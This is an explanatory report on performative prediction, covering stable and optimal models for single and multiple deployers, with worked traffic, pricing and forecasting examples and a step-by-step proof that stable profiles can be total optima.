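# Performative stability and performative optimality when several agents each deploy a model

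## Models that change the data they are judged on

Performative prediction is a branch of machine learning theory about models whose use changes the data on which people later judge them. A model here is any rule with adjustable numbers, called parameters, such as a travel-time forecast, a credit score or a price. A model is performatively stable if it is the best available model for the data that its own use produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model's use would produce. A model can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other, and this happens in more ways when several companies each deploy a model and affect one another's data. The theory began with a single deployer, which is also the case where the definitions are easiest to understand.

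### A route forecast and the traffic it causes

Suppose an app forecasts travel times on two identical roads, A and B. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), a trip on such a road takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of commuters on that road. If a quarter of the commuters take road B on Monday, B takes 40 minutes and A takes 80.

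The developer scores forecasts with a loss, a number that is larger for worse forecasts, such as the squared error in minutes. The data distribution gives the probability of each travel time. Training means choosing the parameters with the lowest average loss on recorded data, and deployment means showing the resulting forecasts to drivers. After training on Monday's data, the app forecasts 40 minutes for B and 80 for A. On Tuesday, drivers see these forecasts and three quarters of them choose B, so B takes 80 minutes and A takes 40. Both forecasts are off by 40 minutes. The developer can retrain, which means fitting the model to the new data and deploying it again, but if drivers keep responding this way, each new forecast will match the previous day's travel times and be off by 40 minutes on the day it is used. A forecast of 60 minutes for each road would be correct if drivers split evenly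 when the two forecasts are equal.

Ezaki and colleagues tested a similar setup with 50 language-model agents as the commuters. When the agents saw the previous day's travel times, about 70% chose the road that had been emptier, and the average trip took 71 minutes, compared with 60 under an even split. Groups of people who got the same reports stayed close to an even split. The effect of a forecast on traffic therefore depends on who reads it, so the developer cannot work out that effect from the forecast alone.

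Evidence also comes from real roads. In March 2026 Google Maps wrongly showed a German motorway as closed for more than half a day. According to the City of Wiesbaden's press release *False Report Circulated for Hours*, many drivers left the motorway and rush-hour traffic in the city suffered badly. Because the motorway was open, the map alone caused the diversion. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in *The power of collaboration*, describe a deliberate test in ten US cities. For six months Google Maps alternated by day between its usual routing and a version that steered trips away from roughly 100 congested road segments per city. Under 2% of trips got a different route, but speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2%.

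The effect also changes with how many drivers follow a navigation service. Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2024), in *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities*, simulated traffic in Milan, Rome and Florence, varying the share of cars that followed a service from none to all. When all the cars followed one, they used roughly 4% to 14% fewer road segments than when none did. In heavy traffic, the services cut emissions at low adoption, but past some threshold the benefit often shrank, and a few services in Rome ended up raising emissions.

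Traffic forecasts tend to prevent what they predict, while some other predictions cause it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. A forecast that a patient will soon be readmitted can trigger follow-up care that prevents the readmission. A forecast that a patient will die can cause the death by leading doctors to withdraw treatment.

### The distribution map and two kinds of risk

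*Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), traces the worry that predictions change the outcomes they predict to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1928 he argued that any authoritative economic forecast would set off activity that changed the outcome, so theory and statistics alone could not make such forecasting work. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose that forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and that the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. If we plot the outcome against the forecast, the curve must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast equals the outcome it causes.

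The machine learning version dates from 2020, when the first version of the founding paper, *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), appeared. The paper introduced the distribution map D, where D(θ) is the probability distribution of the data that results after a model with parameters θ is deployed and the population reacts. Ordinary supervised learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ.

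The map from deployed models to data doesn't specify why people react, so it covers both drivers who change roads and loan applicants who rearrange their finances to look creditworthy. The data can also change discontinuously with the model's predictions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where a student's chance of graduating changes abruptly at a cutoff in the predicted score, because schools often give extra help to students below such a cutoff.

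D simplifies by leaving out memory. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. Actual populations take time to adjust. In some of Ezaki and colleagues' runs, the agents at first got a tip naming the emptier road and a warning that others would crowd it, and nearly all of them stayed on the jammed road. When the researchers switched to plain travel-time reports, trips still averaged 94 to 100 minutes in the first round. From five rounds after the switch, they averaged 67 to 74 minutes, about the same as in populations that had seen the reports from the start. D(θ) is best read as the data after such a settling period.

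With the map in hand, there are two ways to score a model. Write ℓ(z; θ) for the loss of model θ on a data point z. The performative risk of θ is its expected loss on the data that θ itself produces:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ).

The decoupled risk keeps the deployed model and the scored model apart. If φ is in use and θ is only a candidate, then

DPR(φ, θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(φ).

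Developers routinely estimate decoupled risk when they test a new model on last month's records. Decoupled risk equals performative risk when the candidate is the model already in use, so PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ).

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues' two definitions differ only in whose data the rival model has to face.

- A model θ is performatively stable if DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ, θ′) for every other model θ′. The rivals compete on the data that θ produced.
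- A model θ is performatively optimal if DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ′, θ′) for every other model θ′. Each rival competes on the data that it would have produced itself.

Retraining replaces the current model φ with the θ that minimizes DPR(φ, θ). A model is stable if it is a fixed point of this step, meaning that retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Stability matters because nearly everyone retrains their models. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) treats retraining as the standard way to cope with performativity in every application, from recommendations to chatbots.

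An optimum never has a higher performative risk than a stable model, because by definition it has the lowest performative risk of all available models. This doesn't determine how large the gap in risk is, but under suitable conditions on the loss and the map, the two models are close together. For some maps, no stable model exists.

In general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias shifts with the forecast. Let μ be the part of the bias that comes from an observable feature, and ε the strength of the forecast's effect on the bias. Under squared-error loss, the stable parameter is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). They agree only when the forecast has no effect on the coin (ε = 0).

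### One firm choosing a price

A price makes the gap easy to compute, because the whole model is a single number. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, use a problem of this form for ride-share companies that set prices from demand data. For one firm with price x, let demand and loss be

z = 105 − x + noise,

ℓ(z; x) = −z·x + x².

The noise has mean zero. The product z·x is revenue, and the minus sign makes it a loss to minimise. The x² term is a regularization penalty on high prices. Losses here are negative, and lower (more negative) is better.

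Suppose the firm retrains on records from its current price, where average demand is m, and picks the best price for that demand. With m held fixed, the expected loss at price x is −m·x + x², which is lowest at x = m/2. A price is stable if retraining on the demand it produces gives the same price again. Average demand at price x is 105 − x, so a stable price satisfies x = (105 − x)/2, which gives x = 35. Average demand is then 70, and the expected loss is −70·35 + 35² = −1225.

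Now suppose that the firm knows how demand responds. It puts 105 − x in place of m before minimising, and the performative risk becomes

PR(x) = −(105 − x)·x + x² = 2x² − 105x.

The expected loss is lowest at a price of x = 26.25, where it is about −1378 and average demand is 78.75. That loss is 12.5% better than the loss at the stable price.

| Price in use | Average demand | Expected loss | Best price if that demand were fixed |
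|---|---|---|---|
| 26.25 (optimal) | 78.75 | −1378.1 | 39.38 |
| 39.38 | 65.63 | −1033.6 | 32.81 |
| 32.81 | 72.19 | −1292.0 | 36.09 |
| 35 (stable) | 70 | −1225 | 35 |

The first three rows show what happens when the firm starts at the optimal price and then retrains. Based on its records, a price of 39.38 looks clearly better, with a predicted loss of about −1550. When the firm charges that price, demand drops and the actual loss is −1034. The next retraining overshoots 35 in the other direction. Each round halves the distance to 35, so the price settles at 35, where the loss is worse than it was at the starting price.

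Retraining leads the firm to overprice because it ignores part of the slope of the firm's expected loss. Narang and colleagues split this slope into the change with the data held fixed and the change that comes through the data. Here the first part is 2x − m. The second is x, because each extra unit of price drives away one unit of demand, which would have brought in x. Retraining sets only the first part to zero. At a price of 35, the first part is zero but the second is 35, so the firm could reduce its loss by charging slightly less.

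The stable price of 35 counts as overpricing only under the full loss, which includes the penalty. It brings in more revenue than the optimal price of 26.25 (2450 against about 2067). But the penalty does not cause the problem, and removing it makes the problem much worse. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) solves a pricing case in which the loss is just minus revenue, and the stable price is exactly twice the optimal one. With the demand curve above, those prices are 105 and 52.5. At 105 average demand is zero, so on that data every price earns nothing and the firm has no reason to change its price.

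Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say that a deployer can do well by learning, which means fitting current conditions, or by steering the data towards conditions in which a low loss is possible. If the firm charging 35 cuts its price to 26.25, its loss measured on the old demand of 70 rises from −1225 to about −1148. But demand then rises by 8.75 units, each sold at 26.25, which lowers the loss by about 230. Pure retraining, which only learns, would never make this cut, because the whole gain comes from data that do not exist until the price changes.

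### What the data at hand can settle

A firm can check stability with the records it already has. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest collecting data under current conditions, finding the model that minimises the loss on those data, and checking whether the deployed model does as well. At a price of 35, it does. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

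Whether a model is optimal depends on the data other models would have produced, and records from one deployed model don't include that data. Suppose a firm charges 35 and finds an average demand of 70. This is consistent with a demand curve of 105 − x, a demand curve of 140 − 2x, or an average demand of 70 at any price. The price of 35 is stable in all three cases, but the optimal price is 26.25 in the first, about 23.3 in the second and 35 in the third. Collecting more data at the same price would give a more precise estimate of average demand at that price, but it would not show which case is true.

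The right answer can even fail the check. If a firm already charged 26.25, a careful analyst using the firm's own data would recommend raising the price to 39.38.

A record of several different deployments is more informative. Hardt shows that if outcomes respond linearly to the model, three successive models from ordinary retraining are enough to recover the strength of the feedback. In the price case, the price moves from 26.25 to 39.38 (+13.13) and then to 32.81 (−6.56), so the second step is −1/2 times the first. Since the firm sets its price to half of average demand, demand must fall by one unit for each unit of price. The method depends on the response staying the same from one round to the next. If demand drifts for other reasons, the ratio no longer isolates the firm's effect.

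### A second deployer

Competitors can also change the data, and they are particularly hard to account for because they react too. Narang and colleagues give the example of several mapping apps that forecast travel times in the same city. Every app's forecasts influence which routes drivers take, and therefore the travel times that each app records. D(θ) is then not well defined for any single app, because the same θ yields different data depending on what the others have deployed.

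In the price example, suppose the firm's demand rises by half a unit for each unit that a rival charges. If the rival charges 20, average demand becomes 115 − x. The firm still charges 35, but average demand is now 80 and the best price for that demand is 40. The firm's price is no longer stable because of the rival's decision. If the firm moves to 40, customers leave for the rival, which changes the rival's records and gives it a reason to retrain. Stability therefore depends on both prices together. "Optimal" also becomes ambiguous. It could mean the lowest loss that one firm can reach while the rival's price stays fixed, or the lowest combined loss for the two firms.

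## Stable profile, Nash profile and total optimum

When several agents deploy models, there are three conditions to distinguish instead of two. An agent is any party that chooses and deploys a model, such as a firm that sets a price, and a profile is a list of deployed models, one for each agent. In a stable profile, each model is the best one for the data that the whole profile produces. In a Nash profile, no agent can lower its own expected loss by switching models while the others keep theirs, even when the agent accounts for how the switch changes its own data. A total optimum is a profile that minimizes the sum of all the agents' losses. With a single agent, a Nash profile and a total optimum are the same, because the agent's own loss is the total.

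### Definitions for n agents

Write θ_i for agent i's model, θ = (θ_1, …, θ_n) for the profile, and θ_−i for the models of everyone except i. The distribution map D_i gives the data that agent i sees, and D_i(θ) can depend on all n models. Performative and decoupled risk keep their earlier meanings, now with one of each per agent:

PR_i(θ) = the average of ℓ_i(z; θ_i) over z drawn from D_i(θ),

DPR_i(φ, θ_i′) = the average of ℓ_i(z; θ_i′) over z drawn from D_i(φ),

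where φ is the deployed profile and θ_i′ is a candidate model for agent i. With this notation, the definitions are:

- θ is a stable profile if DPR_i(θ, θ_i) ≤ DPR_i(θ, θ_i′) for every agent i and every alternative model θ_i′.
- θ is a Nash profile if PR_i(θ) ≤ PR_i(θ_i′, θ_−i) for every agent i and every alternative model θ_i′.
- θ is a total optimum if PR_1(θ) + … + PR_n(θ) ≤ PR_1(θ′) + … + PR_n(θ′) for every other profile θ′.

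The definitions differ in how the data respond when agents consider other models. For stability, the data stay fixed. For a Nash profile, agent i's data change as they would if only agent i switched models. For a total optimum, any number of agents can switch at once, and everyone's data change accordingly.

The Nash profile is named after the Nash equilibrium in game theory, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The definition keeps the rivals' models fixed, so it leaves out their later reactions. If a firm cuts its price and its rival then cuts too, the Nash condition includes only the effect of the first cut.

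### The model of Narang and colleagues

Narang and colleagues defined the stable profile and the Nash profile for n agents. Their motivating examples include the mapping apps and several universities that train classifiers to decide whom to admit. Students apply to more than one university and tailor their applications to all of them, so each university's admission rule affects the applications the others receive. The ride-share platforms affect one another because passengers and drivers compare prices.

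Narang and colleagues add an example with two websites that predict the margin of an election. A prediction of a large margin can discourage people from voting, and voters may look at both sites, so each site's prediction can change the result that the other site is predicting.

As with a single deployer, the distribution maps give only the overall result of people's reactions. Narang and colleagues also assume that each agent can observe the others' decisions. They argue that if the public can react to a decision, competitors can too. This argument is more convincing for a posted price than for an admission rule, which applicants may know only roughly.

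An agent's loss can also depend on the other agents' models directly, not just through the data. Narang and colleagues call a game separable if each agent's loss depends only on its own model and its own data, and they consider this the usual case. The definitions above assume separability. In a separable game, each agent can retrain without knowing what the others are about to deploy, because once it has its data, it faces an ordinary training problem.

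### Three parts of the slope

For a single firm, the slope of the expected loss has one part with the data held fixed and another that comes through the data. Narang and colleagues call these parts P_i and Q_i for agent i. The slope of the total loss needs a further part, R_i, because agent i's model also changes the other agents' data:

slope of the total loss with respect to θ_i = P_i + Q_i + R_i.

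- P_i is the fit to present data. It is the slope of agent i's expected loss as its model changes, with the data held at D_i(θ).
- Q_i is own influence. It is the slope of agent i's expected loss as its data respond to a change in θ_i, with the model that it scores on those data held fixed.
- R_i is cross influence. It is the sum of the slopes of all the other agents' expected losses as their data respond to a change in θ_i.

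Suppose a university gives more weight to one exam. P_i measures how much better or worse the new rule sorts the applications the university already has. Q_i covers the change in its future applications as students spend more time preparing for that exam. Many of these students also apply elsewhere, and R_i covers how their preparation affects other universities' admission decisions. If the preparation teaches students something useful, Q_i and R_i may both be favourable. If it only raises their scores, the exam may become less informative for every university that uses it.

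In a stable profile, P_i = 0 for every agent i. In a Nash profile, P_i + Q_i = 0 for every agent, and in a total optimum, P_i + Q_i + R_i = 0 for every agent. With only one agent, there are no others to affect, so R_i = 0 and the Nash and total-optimum conditions are the same.

A zero slope is not always enough to identify a profile. Narang and colleagues explain that P_i = 0 for every agent is equivalent to stability if each loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, in the agent's own model. The condition for a Nash profile is less conclusive because the data change along with the model. Even if the loss is convex on any fixed data, the performative risk may not be, and its slope can then be zero at a point that is not the agent's best choice. The price example avoids this problem because all of its expected losses are convex.

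### Two firms with linked demand

The earlier price example extends to two firms with prices x_1 and x_2. Firm i's demand and loss are

z_i = 105 − x_i + 0.5·x_j + noise,

ℓ_i(z_i; x_i) = −z_i·x_i + x_i²,

where j is the other firm. The only new term is 0.5·x_j, the demand that firm i gains from its rival's price. This is a version of Narang and colleagues' ride-share game with a single location. The numbers are illustrative, and the results below are a worked calculation that does not appear in their paper.

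Write m_i for firm i's average demand, 105 − x_i + 0.5·x_j. The three parts of the slope are

P_i = 2x_i − m_i,

Q_i = x_i,

R_i = −0.5·x_j.

P_i and Q_i have the same form as for a single firm. R_i is negative because each extra unit of price moves half a unit of demand to the other firm, which sells it at x_j and so has a lower loss.

For the stable profile, P_i = 0 gives 2x_i = 105 − x_i + 0.5·x_j, or 3x_i − 0.5·x_j = 105. The same equation holds with the firms swapped, and subtracting one from the other shows that the two prices are equal. The condition then becomes 2.5x = 105, so x = 42. Average demand is 105 − 42 + 21 = 84, each firm's expected loss is −84·42 + 42² = −1764, and the total is −3528.

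For the Nash profile, adding Q_i gives 4x_i − 0.5·x_j = 105. The prices are again equal, so 3.5x = 105 and x = 30. Average demand is 90, and each firm's expected loss is −90·30 + 30² = −1800, for a total of −3600.

For the total optimum, adding R_i gives 4x_i − x_j = 105, so 3x = 105 and x = 35. Average demand is 87.5, each firm's expected loss is −87.5·35 + 35² = −1837.5, and the total is −3675. The price equals the single firm's stable price in the earlier example, a coincidence that depends on the value 0.5.

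| Profile | Price at each firm | Average demand at each firm | P_i | Q_i | R_i | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 42 | 84 | 0 | 42 | −21 | −3528 |
| Nash | 30 | 90 | −30 | 30 | −15 | −3600 |
| Total optimum | 35 | 87.5 | −17.5 | 35 | −17.5 | −3675 |

For the two firms together, the stable price is too high and the Nash price is too low. Firms that retrain ignore how their prices influence their own demand and their rival's. These influences have opposite signs, but the one on a firm's own demand is twice as large, so at the stable price of 42 the total loss would fall if either firm charged slightly less. Firms in the Nash profile account for the customers a higher price would drive away, but not for the benefit to the rival, which picks up half of that demand, so they charge less than would be best for both.

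A firm that knows its own demand curve can gain by leaving the stable profile. If its rival stays at 42, its best price is 31.5, which improves its loss from −1764 to −1984.5. But the rival loses customers, and its loss worsens from −1764 to −1543.5. The total is still exactly −3528, so the firm's entire gain comes at the rival's expense. If the rival also knows its own demand curve, its best reply is to charge about 30.2. Further replies bring both prices to 30, where both firms are better off than they were at 42.

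The total optimum is better still for both firms, but each has a reason to leave it too. If one firm keeps its price at 35, the other can cut its price to about 30.6 and lower its loss from −1837.5 to about −1876, which raises the first firm's loss to about −1761. In the Nash profile, neither firm can gain by changing its price alone, although both would gain if they raised their prices to 35 together.

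The Nash profile can have a higher total loss than the stable profile. Its total loss is lower in this example and, by a small margin, in Narang and colleagues' ride-share simulation, but the order reverses if the cross effect on demand is 0.8 instead of 0.5.

The zero-slope conditions also assume that the firms can charge any price. Under a legal price cap of 25, both firms would charge 25 in all three profiles, because P_i, P_i + Q_i and P_i + Q_i + R_i are all negative at that price.

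### What the total leaves open

The total optimum depends on the relative scale of the agents' losses, but the stable and Nash profiles do not. Suppose firm 1 reports its losses in a currency worth half as much, which doubles every figure. Its best choice in any given situation does not change, so the stable prices stay at 42 and the Nash prices at 30. But firm 1's losses now have twice the weight in the sum, so the total optimum moves to a price of about 33.5 for firm 1 and 38.8 for firm 2.

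At those prices firm 2's loss is about −1713, worse than its −1800 in the Nash profile. A total optimum can therefore leave one agent worse off than if each minimized its own loss. The two firms in the original example both gain only because they are identical and count equally. When the agents are as different as a small college and a large university, the total is meaningful only once someone has decided how to weigh one agent's errors against another's.

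The total also includes only the losses of the agents that deploy models. A passenger would rather pay 30 than 35, but neither firm's loss includes the passengers' costs.

### Shared data and separate data

The two firms in the price example have separate demand records, but mapping apps all see the same travel times. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied the shared case, in which one distribution map D(θ) serves all the agents. Their example is a group of hedge funds that forecast the same asset prices and then trade on their forecasts. Each fund's influence on the price depends on its capital. All the agents in this model also have the same loss function, so the funds' losses are directly comparable and adding them up is less arbitrary.

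When agents share a distribution and a loss, own influence and cross influence are closely related. Suppose ten mapping apps all deploy the same model and one of them makes a small change. Travel times shift for all ten, and because their models are identical, the shift affects each app's loss equally. R_i is then exactly nine times Q_i. An app that allows for its own influence counts only a tenth of the effect its change has on the total loss through the data, but any change in the data that helps this app also helps the other nine. For the two pricing firms, Q_i and R_i have opposite signs, because a shift in demand that helps one firm hurts the other.

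Whether the agents share a distribution is partly a matter of notation. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) uses one shared distribution but gives each agent its own loss. A single data point can then be a list with one entry for each agent, and each agent's loss can depend only on its own entry, as in the paper's worked example with squared errors. The price example fits the same form if z is the pair of demands (z_1, z_2). In slides on a later version of their paper, Piliouras and Yu also give each agent its own loss. So a shared distribution is not enough for the tenfold relation for the mapping apps, which also requires that the agents have the same loss and deploy the same model.

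Influence can also be limited to some pairs of agents. In *Network Effects in Performative Prediction Games* (2023), each agent's data depend on its own model and those of its neighbours in a network. R_i then includes only the agents whose data agent i can affect, and it is zero if agent i affects no other agent's data.

Li, Yau and Wai (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction with Greedy Deployment and Consensus Seeking Agents*, removed cross influence, so each agent's data respond only to its own model, as when each bank's customers never look at another bank. The agents are still connected because they want to agree on one common model. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a stable solution in this setting is a single model that minimises the average loss over all the agents' current data, with equal weight for each agent. This model need not be the best for any one agent's data,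 so it may not meet the definition of a stable profile given above.

### Names for the three profiles

The literature has no common vocabulary for these profiles, and "performatively optimal" is the most confusing term. Piliouras and Yu call a profile performatively optimal if it minimises the total loss. But *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the Nash equilibrium as the multi-player counterpart of performative optimality. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) does the same for agents that learn policies (rules for choosing actions) in an environment that changes in response to the policies they deploy.

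Both choices are consistent with the original definition, because the Nash profile and the total optimum are the same for a single agent. With more than one agent they can differ, so "the optimal price" in the price example could mean either 30 or 35.

"Stable" can also have two meanings. The 2022 version of Piliouras and Yu's paper defines one kind of stability, in which retraining leaves the profile unchanged. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, the 2023 version defines two. A profile is "ex-ante" performatively stable if each model is the best one for the data that the current profile produces. This report calls that a stable profile. A profile is "ex-post" performatively stable, and so a Nash profile, if no agent could do better by switching models, given the data that would exist after its switch. At a price of 30, the two firms are ex-post stable, but if they retrained on their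 records, each would raise its price to 45.

| Profile | Piliouras and Yu, 2022 version | Later version, as described by Kehrenberg and colleagues | Narang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable profile | Performatively stable | Ex-ante performatively stable | Performatively stable equilibrium |
| Nash profile | No definition | Ex-post performatively stable | Nash equilibrium |
| Total optimum | Performatively optimal | Performatively optimal | Social optimum |

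The meaning of "Nash equilibrium" depends on the game. Narang and colleagues define a stable profile as a Nash equilibrium of a "static game", in which the data stay fixed at whatever the current profile produces. They use "Nash equilibrium" alone for the game in which the data change with the profile. The prices of 42 and 42 are thus a Nash equilibrium of the static game but not of the second game.

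*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) applies the concept of Nash equilibrium to a single forecaster, using a two-player "oracle game". One player chooses a prediction p and is scored on how well it matches a second prediction, q. The other chooses q and is scored on how well it matches the outcome that p would bring about. A prediction p is performatively stable exactly when it is part of a Nash equilibrium of this game. If the player who chooses p moves first and the other responds, the result is instead the performatively optimal prediction, because the first player can take into account how q will depend on p.

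The meaning of "performative risk" also varies. Mahrous and Di Pietro use it for the expected loss of a candidate model on data from a separately specified profile, which is the decoupled risk defined above. Minimising this risk one agent at a time, with the deployed profile held fixed, leads to a stable profile, whereas minimising performative risk in the sense of PR_i one agent at a time leads to a Nash profile. In the price example, if the rival charges 42, a firm that also starts at 42 would keep its price under the first definition and cut it to 31.5 under the second.

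## When a stable profile is also the total optimum

In the price example, firms that retrain end up charging 42 when both would do better at 35. Piliouras and Yu found a class of problems where this gap does not arise, because a profile is stable exactly when it minimises the total loss. Their agents share one data distribution and one loss function, but the result also depends on how the outcome reacts, and in particular on each prediction pushing the outcome away from itself.

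### The model

Each of n agents predicts the same number y from the same list of features x. In the hedge-fund example, x is macroeconomic data and y is a future price. Agent i's model θ_i is a list of weights, one per feature, and its prediction is θ_i·x, the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. The weights are nonnegative and add up to one, so the set of possible models is a simplex. A fund that predicts the price with a weighted average of analysts' forecasts has a model of this kind. The loss is the squared error, (y − θ_i·x)².

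The outcome depends on the features and on everyone's predictions:

y = θ_0·x − λ_1(θ_1·x) − … − λ_n(θ_n·x) + noise.

Here θ_0 describes how the outcome would depend on the features if predictions had no effect. The number λ_i > 0 is agent i's influence, such as a fund's capital. If agent i raises its prediction by one unit, the outcome falls by λ_i. Forecasts of a slow road work roughly like this, since they keep drivers away. In Piliouras and Yu's slides, the influence of a traffic forecast grows with the number of drivers who follow it.

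The deployed models change only y, not the features or the noise, so the setup does not cover loan applicants who rearrange their finances to get a better score. Piliouras and Yu acknowledge this limitation.

They prove that exactly one stable profile exists if no feature is redundant, meaning that no weighted combination of the features is always zero. They also prove that this profile is the total optimum.

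Their simulations use two independent features with mean zero and variances 3 and 7. The noise has variance 1, and θ_0 is zero. Suppose two funds each have an influence of 0.5. In the stable profile, both put a weight of 0.7 on the first feature and 0.3 on the second, and each has an expected loss of 9.4. If one fund moves to weights of 0.6 and 0.4, its own loss rises to 9.625 and the other fund's to 9.425.

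Neither fund predicts well in this profile. If all the weights were zero, the outcome would be pure noise and each fund's loss would be 1, but the weights have to add up to one. So the stable profile is the total optimum even though this restriction increases both funds' losses.

### The proof, step by step

We write g_i for the gradient of agent i's expected loss with the data held fixed. It extends P_i from the three-part slope to several weights, with one slope for each weight.

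1. At a stable profile, all agents deploy the same model. Each of them minimises the same expected squared error, on the same data, over the same set of models. Because no feature is redundant, this error is strictly convex in the weights, so only one model minimises it. All the agents therefore have the same θ and the same gradient g.

2. No allowed change in the weights has a downhill slope on the present data. If Δ is a change that keeps the weights on the simplex, then g·Δ is zero or positive, because otherwise a small step along Δ would give a better model and the profile would not be stable. The gradient itself need not be zero. In the two-fund case it is (8.4, 8.4). Shrinking both weights would lower the loss, but the simplex allows only a shift of weight from one feature to the other, and then the two slopes cancel.

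3. Agent k's gradient of the total loss is (1 + nλ_k)·g. When agent k changes its weights by Δ, its prediction rises by Δ·x and the outcome falls by λ_k(Δ·x). An agent's error is the gap between outcome and prediction, so this fall affects each agent exactly as if it had raised its own prediction by λ_k(Δ·x). Agent k's own change contributes g, and the shift in the outcome contributes λ_k·g for each of the n agents. This step uses the linear shift in the outcome and a loss that depends only on the gap.

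4. Since λ_k is positive, 1 + nλ_k is positive too. A positive multiple of g has the same uphill and downhill directions as g, so no allowed change by any agent, or by several at once, has a downhill slope for the total loss. Only this step needs the sign of the influence.

5. The total loss is convex in the whole profile, because each agent's error is linear in everyone's weights and the square of a linear function is convex. A convex function that has no allowed downhill direction at some point is at its minimum there. The stable profile is therefore a total optimum.

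The converse also holds. The total loss is strictly convex, because two different profiles cannot give every agent the same errors, so there is only one total optimum. A stable profile exists and is a total optimum, so the only total optimum is stable.

The appendix to the 2022 version shortens this argument and gives agent k's gradient of the total loss as (1 + nλ_k)·g_k at every profile. In general the gradient is g_k + λ_k·(g_1 + … + g_n), and the two expressions are equal only where the agents' gradients are equal. The result still holds, but proving it requires first showing that the agents deploy the same model.

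The Nash profile is also the same as the stable profile. At any profile, P_k + Q_k = (1 + λ_k)·g_k, a positive multiple of g_k, so an agent that accounts for its own influence makes the same choice as one that ignores it. This fits Kehrenberg and colleagues' account of the later version, in which all three profiles coincide. For the two pricing firms, by contrast, neither Q_i nor R_i is a multiple of P_i.

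### Why no agent wants a different profile

The same set-up gives a stronger result than the theorem about the sum. Agent i's error depends on the models only through

θ_i + λ_1θ_1 + … + λ_nθ_n.

Let L be the sum of all the influences. Because every λ is positive, the expression equals (1 + L) times a weighted average of the agents' models, and an average of models on the simplex is also on the simplex. So whatever the agents deploy, agent i's loss is the same as if every agent had deployed that average. The stable profile uses the best common model, so no other profile can give any agent a lower loss.

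This removes the need to decide how to weigh one agent's loss against another's. The total optimum moved when one pricing firm doubled its loss figures by reporting them in another currency, but here it would not move, because the same profile is best for each agent separately. The stable model also depends on the influences only through L, so ten funds with an influence of 0.1 each would deploy the same model as two funds with 0.5 each.

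The agents may not find this profile, however. Piliouras and Yu prove that gradual learning in the same model can become chaotic when L is large.

### A prediction that helps to fulfil itself

Now suppose that one agent's predictions pull the outcome towards themselves. Two sites each publish a single number between 0 and 1 as a forecast of

y = 0.7 + 0.6θ_1 − 0.1θ_2 + noise.

This is Piliouras and Yu's model with one free parameter per agent, except that site 1's influence, λ_1 = −0.6, has the wrong sign. Site 2's influence, λ_2, is 0.1. Both sites still share the data, the squared-error loss and the set of models. The noise adds the same amount to every loss, so we need to compare only the excess loss, which is the squared gap between a forecast and the average outcome.

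Both sites aim to match the average outcome, so in a stable profile they publish the same forecast. If that forecast is below 1, the average outcome exceeds it, and both sites would raise theirs. The only stable profile is therefore (1, 1), where the average outcome is 1.2 and both forecasts are 0.2 too low.

| Profile | Site 1's forecast | Site 2's forecast | Average outcome | Site 1's excess loss | Site 2's excess loss | Total |
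|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| Total optimum | 0.923 | 1 | 1.154 | 0.053 | 0.024 | 0.077 |
| Best for site 2 | 0.667 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.111 |

At (1, 1), both sites would forecast more than 1 if the scale allowed it. For each 0.1 that site 1 cuts from its forecast, the outcome falls by 0.06 towards the top of the scale. Site 2's gap therefore shrinks by 0.06, while site 1's grows by 0.04 because its forecast falls faster than the outcome. Since the two gaps start out equal, a small first cut lowers the total loss. In the total optimum, site 1 accepts a larger loss to help site 2.

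In this example, step 4 of the proof fails because the factor 1 + nλ_1 is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. A change that would improve site 1's objective on its present data therefore lowers the total. The profile (1, 1) is still the Nash profile. Site 1's own-influence factor, 1 + λ_1, is positive (0.4), so cutting its forecast would only hurt site 1.

Step 4 requires only 1 + nλ_k > 0, so it still holds when an influence is self-fulfilling, provided the influence is below 1/n. With two agents, the limit is 0.5. If site 1's coefficient were 0.45 instead of 0.6, (1, 1) would be both the stable profile and the total optimum. With ten agents, the limit falls to 0.1, because the same shift in the outcome helps nine other agents instead of one.

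The cap on the forecasts matters as much as the signs of the influences. If the scale ran up to 2, both sites would forecast 1.4 in the stable profile and the average outcome would be 1.4. Neither site would have any excess loss, so no other profile could do better, whatever the signs of the influences.

### Data that do not react, and models that fit perfectly

With flexible enough models, a stable profile is also a total optimum, for a reason that has little to do with Piliouras and Yu's proof. Suppose that each agent's expected loss is the sum of a misfit, which a good enough model can reduce to zero, and a noise term that is the same at every profile. If the models remove the misfit at a stable profile, every agent has the lowest loss that any profile allows, so the profile is a total optimum. This holds even if the agents have different loss functions and different data, and their influences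 can have either sign.

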